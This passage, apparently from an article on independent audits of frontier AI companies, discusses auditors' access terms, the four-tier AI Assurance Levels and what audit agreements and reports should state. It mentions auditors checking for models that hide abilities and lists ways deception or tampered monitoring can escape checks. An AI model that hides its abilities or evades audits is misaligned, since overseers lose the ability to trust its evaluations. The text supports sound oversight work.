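An auditor should try to confirm what staff tell it anyway, so part of this rule adds little work. But some of what staff know leaves no record an outsider could find, such as an objection raised in a meeting without minutes. In those cases, OpenAI decides whether the public learns the content or only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Even if OpenAI did attest to an employee's account, that would not be independent evidence, because the attestation is also a statement by the owner.

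Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, object that these terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He argues that the dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees wary of talking to assessors.

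These arrangements give evaluators more access than they had before, when few outsiders had seen raw reasoning, training checkpoints and internal test results together. However, each company still chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement, and OpenAI's assessors do not have the access that Altman promised.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much a reader should believe an audit, which terms such as "deep access" and "employee-like access" do not show. Each level requires a certain depth of access, as well as time, staff and auditor independence. An audit with white-box access for a week would still fall far short of the third level.

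| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access it assumes | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and logits; filters on or off; written statements from the company | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing use; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
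| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; the training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that involves compromised monitoring, several parties or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

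Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for models that hide abilities, and uses statistical tests to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. But it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believes that the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat. At AAL-4, auditors would destructively test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing.

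By these criteria, the Hugging Face investigation was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, although the researchers saw material that most AAL-1 auditors would not. Transluce's six weeks fit AAL-1, though it also had some of the internal documents that belong to AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It cannot be AAL-3 because METR may not examine the model's architecture, and AAL-3 requires the authority to examine everything. Accenture could not conduct an AAL-3 audit of Anthropic on its present terms, because the company under audit cannot fund an audit at that level.

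The scale rates confidence in a company's overall safety, but an auditor can sometimes verify a narrower claim with much more confidence. For example, a lender can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove its approval gap on 4,000 applications, and an auditor can check decision letters to see whether the lender uses the model it committed to. This is strong evidence even if the lender tries to cheat, and it doesn't require an auditor to spend years inside the company.

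The reverse mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, is to treat a sound finding about one model as a finding about the whole company. A developer may have dozens of versions, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tests only the flagship model may assess it correctly but miss the riskiest version.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that there be a fair way to settle disputes. They cite the standards for financial auditors' opinions. But under those standards, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and does not presume that the accounts are false. An AI auditor can do the same by leaving the affected claim unverified and giving the owner's reason for refusing.

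### What to put in the agreement and the report

The agreement determines what the auditor can report, so the agreement and the report need the same headings. Several evaluators already use AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. An auditor who suspects that the owner may cheat needs more detail than AEF-1 asks for about where each result came from.

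| Item | What the agreement should provide | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A commitment to the weights, system prompt, filters and settings before testing, and the right to compare them with the public service | The hash, the date, how the auditor checked the match, and which other versions it did not test |
| Access used | Each technique by name, such as fine-tuning or reading activations, instead of "grey-box" or "white-box" | The techniques used and the settings for each |
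| Access refused | Written reasons for every refusal, and the right to publish that it happened | Each request the owner refused or cut down, its reason, and the claim left unchecked |
| Time | Working days counted from the day access works, with more if records arrive late | Days agreed, days received, and tests dropped for lack of time |
| Who ran the tests | The auditor's control of the machine, or a way to verify the results | For each result, whether the auditor, the owner or an AI agent produced it, and on whose machine |
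| Staff | Private interviews with people the auditor chooses, and protection from retaliation | How many people the auditor asked for and met, who selected them, and whether the owner listened in |
| Redactions | A short list of permitted grounds, a deadline, and someone outside the company to settle disputes | Where each redaction falls, its ground, whether it affects a conclusion, and who holds the full text |
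| Money and ties | No payment that depends on the result | Fees, free computing, other business, personal ties, and any edits the owner suggested |
| Expiry | Notice of every change to the model or service | The changes that would make each finding out of date |

The entry on redactions needs care because what a company considers a trade secret may also be evidence of a risk. Before the owner sees the draft, the auditor can give a regulator a hash of the full text. If the regulator later obtains that text, it can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it. The published version should mark every redaction so that readers can see where text was removed.

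The owner can reasonably correct factual errors in a draft. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary, that METR had approved the final text, and that the work was unpaid. METR also said it had assessed the model's ability to speed up AI research, but not whether the model behaves as intended.

The most important label in the report is the one that identifies findings which rest on the owner's word. Suppose an auditor has spent 20 working days on the developer's claim. The developer allowed fine-tuning in a supervised room but refused to show its training data. The auditor could present the main findings like this:

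| Finding | Evidence | Does it rest on the owner's word? |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on hacking examples, the model failed all 50 attempts at a simulated attack | The auditor ran the test on the committed weights, on a machine it had set up | No |
| The public service gave answers that match the committed weights on 300 requests about cyberattacks | The auditor collected the answers through ordinary accounts and replayed them | No for these requests; the developer could still send others to another model |
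| The developer's own tests in March also found no successful attack | The developer supplied the log, and its hashes match those it sent at the time | Partly; the developer may have left tests out of the log |
| The training data contained no hacking manuals | The developer's written statement, after it refused access to the data | Entirely |
| No unreleased version can carry out an attack | A statement by one manager, whom the developer chose for interview | Entirely |

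A summary on the first page must not go beyond this table. It should give test results only for the named version, and state that the auditor did not verify the developer's claims about its training data and unreleased models.
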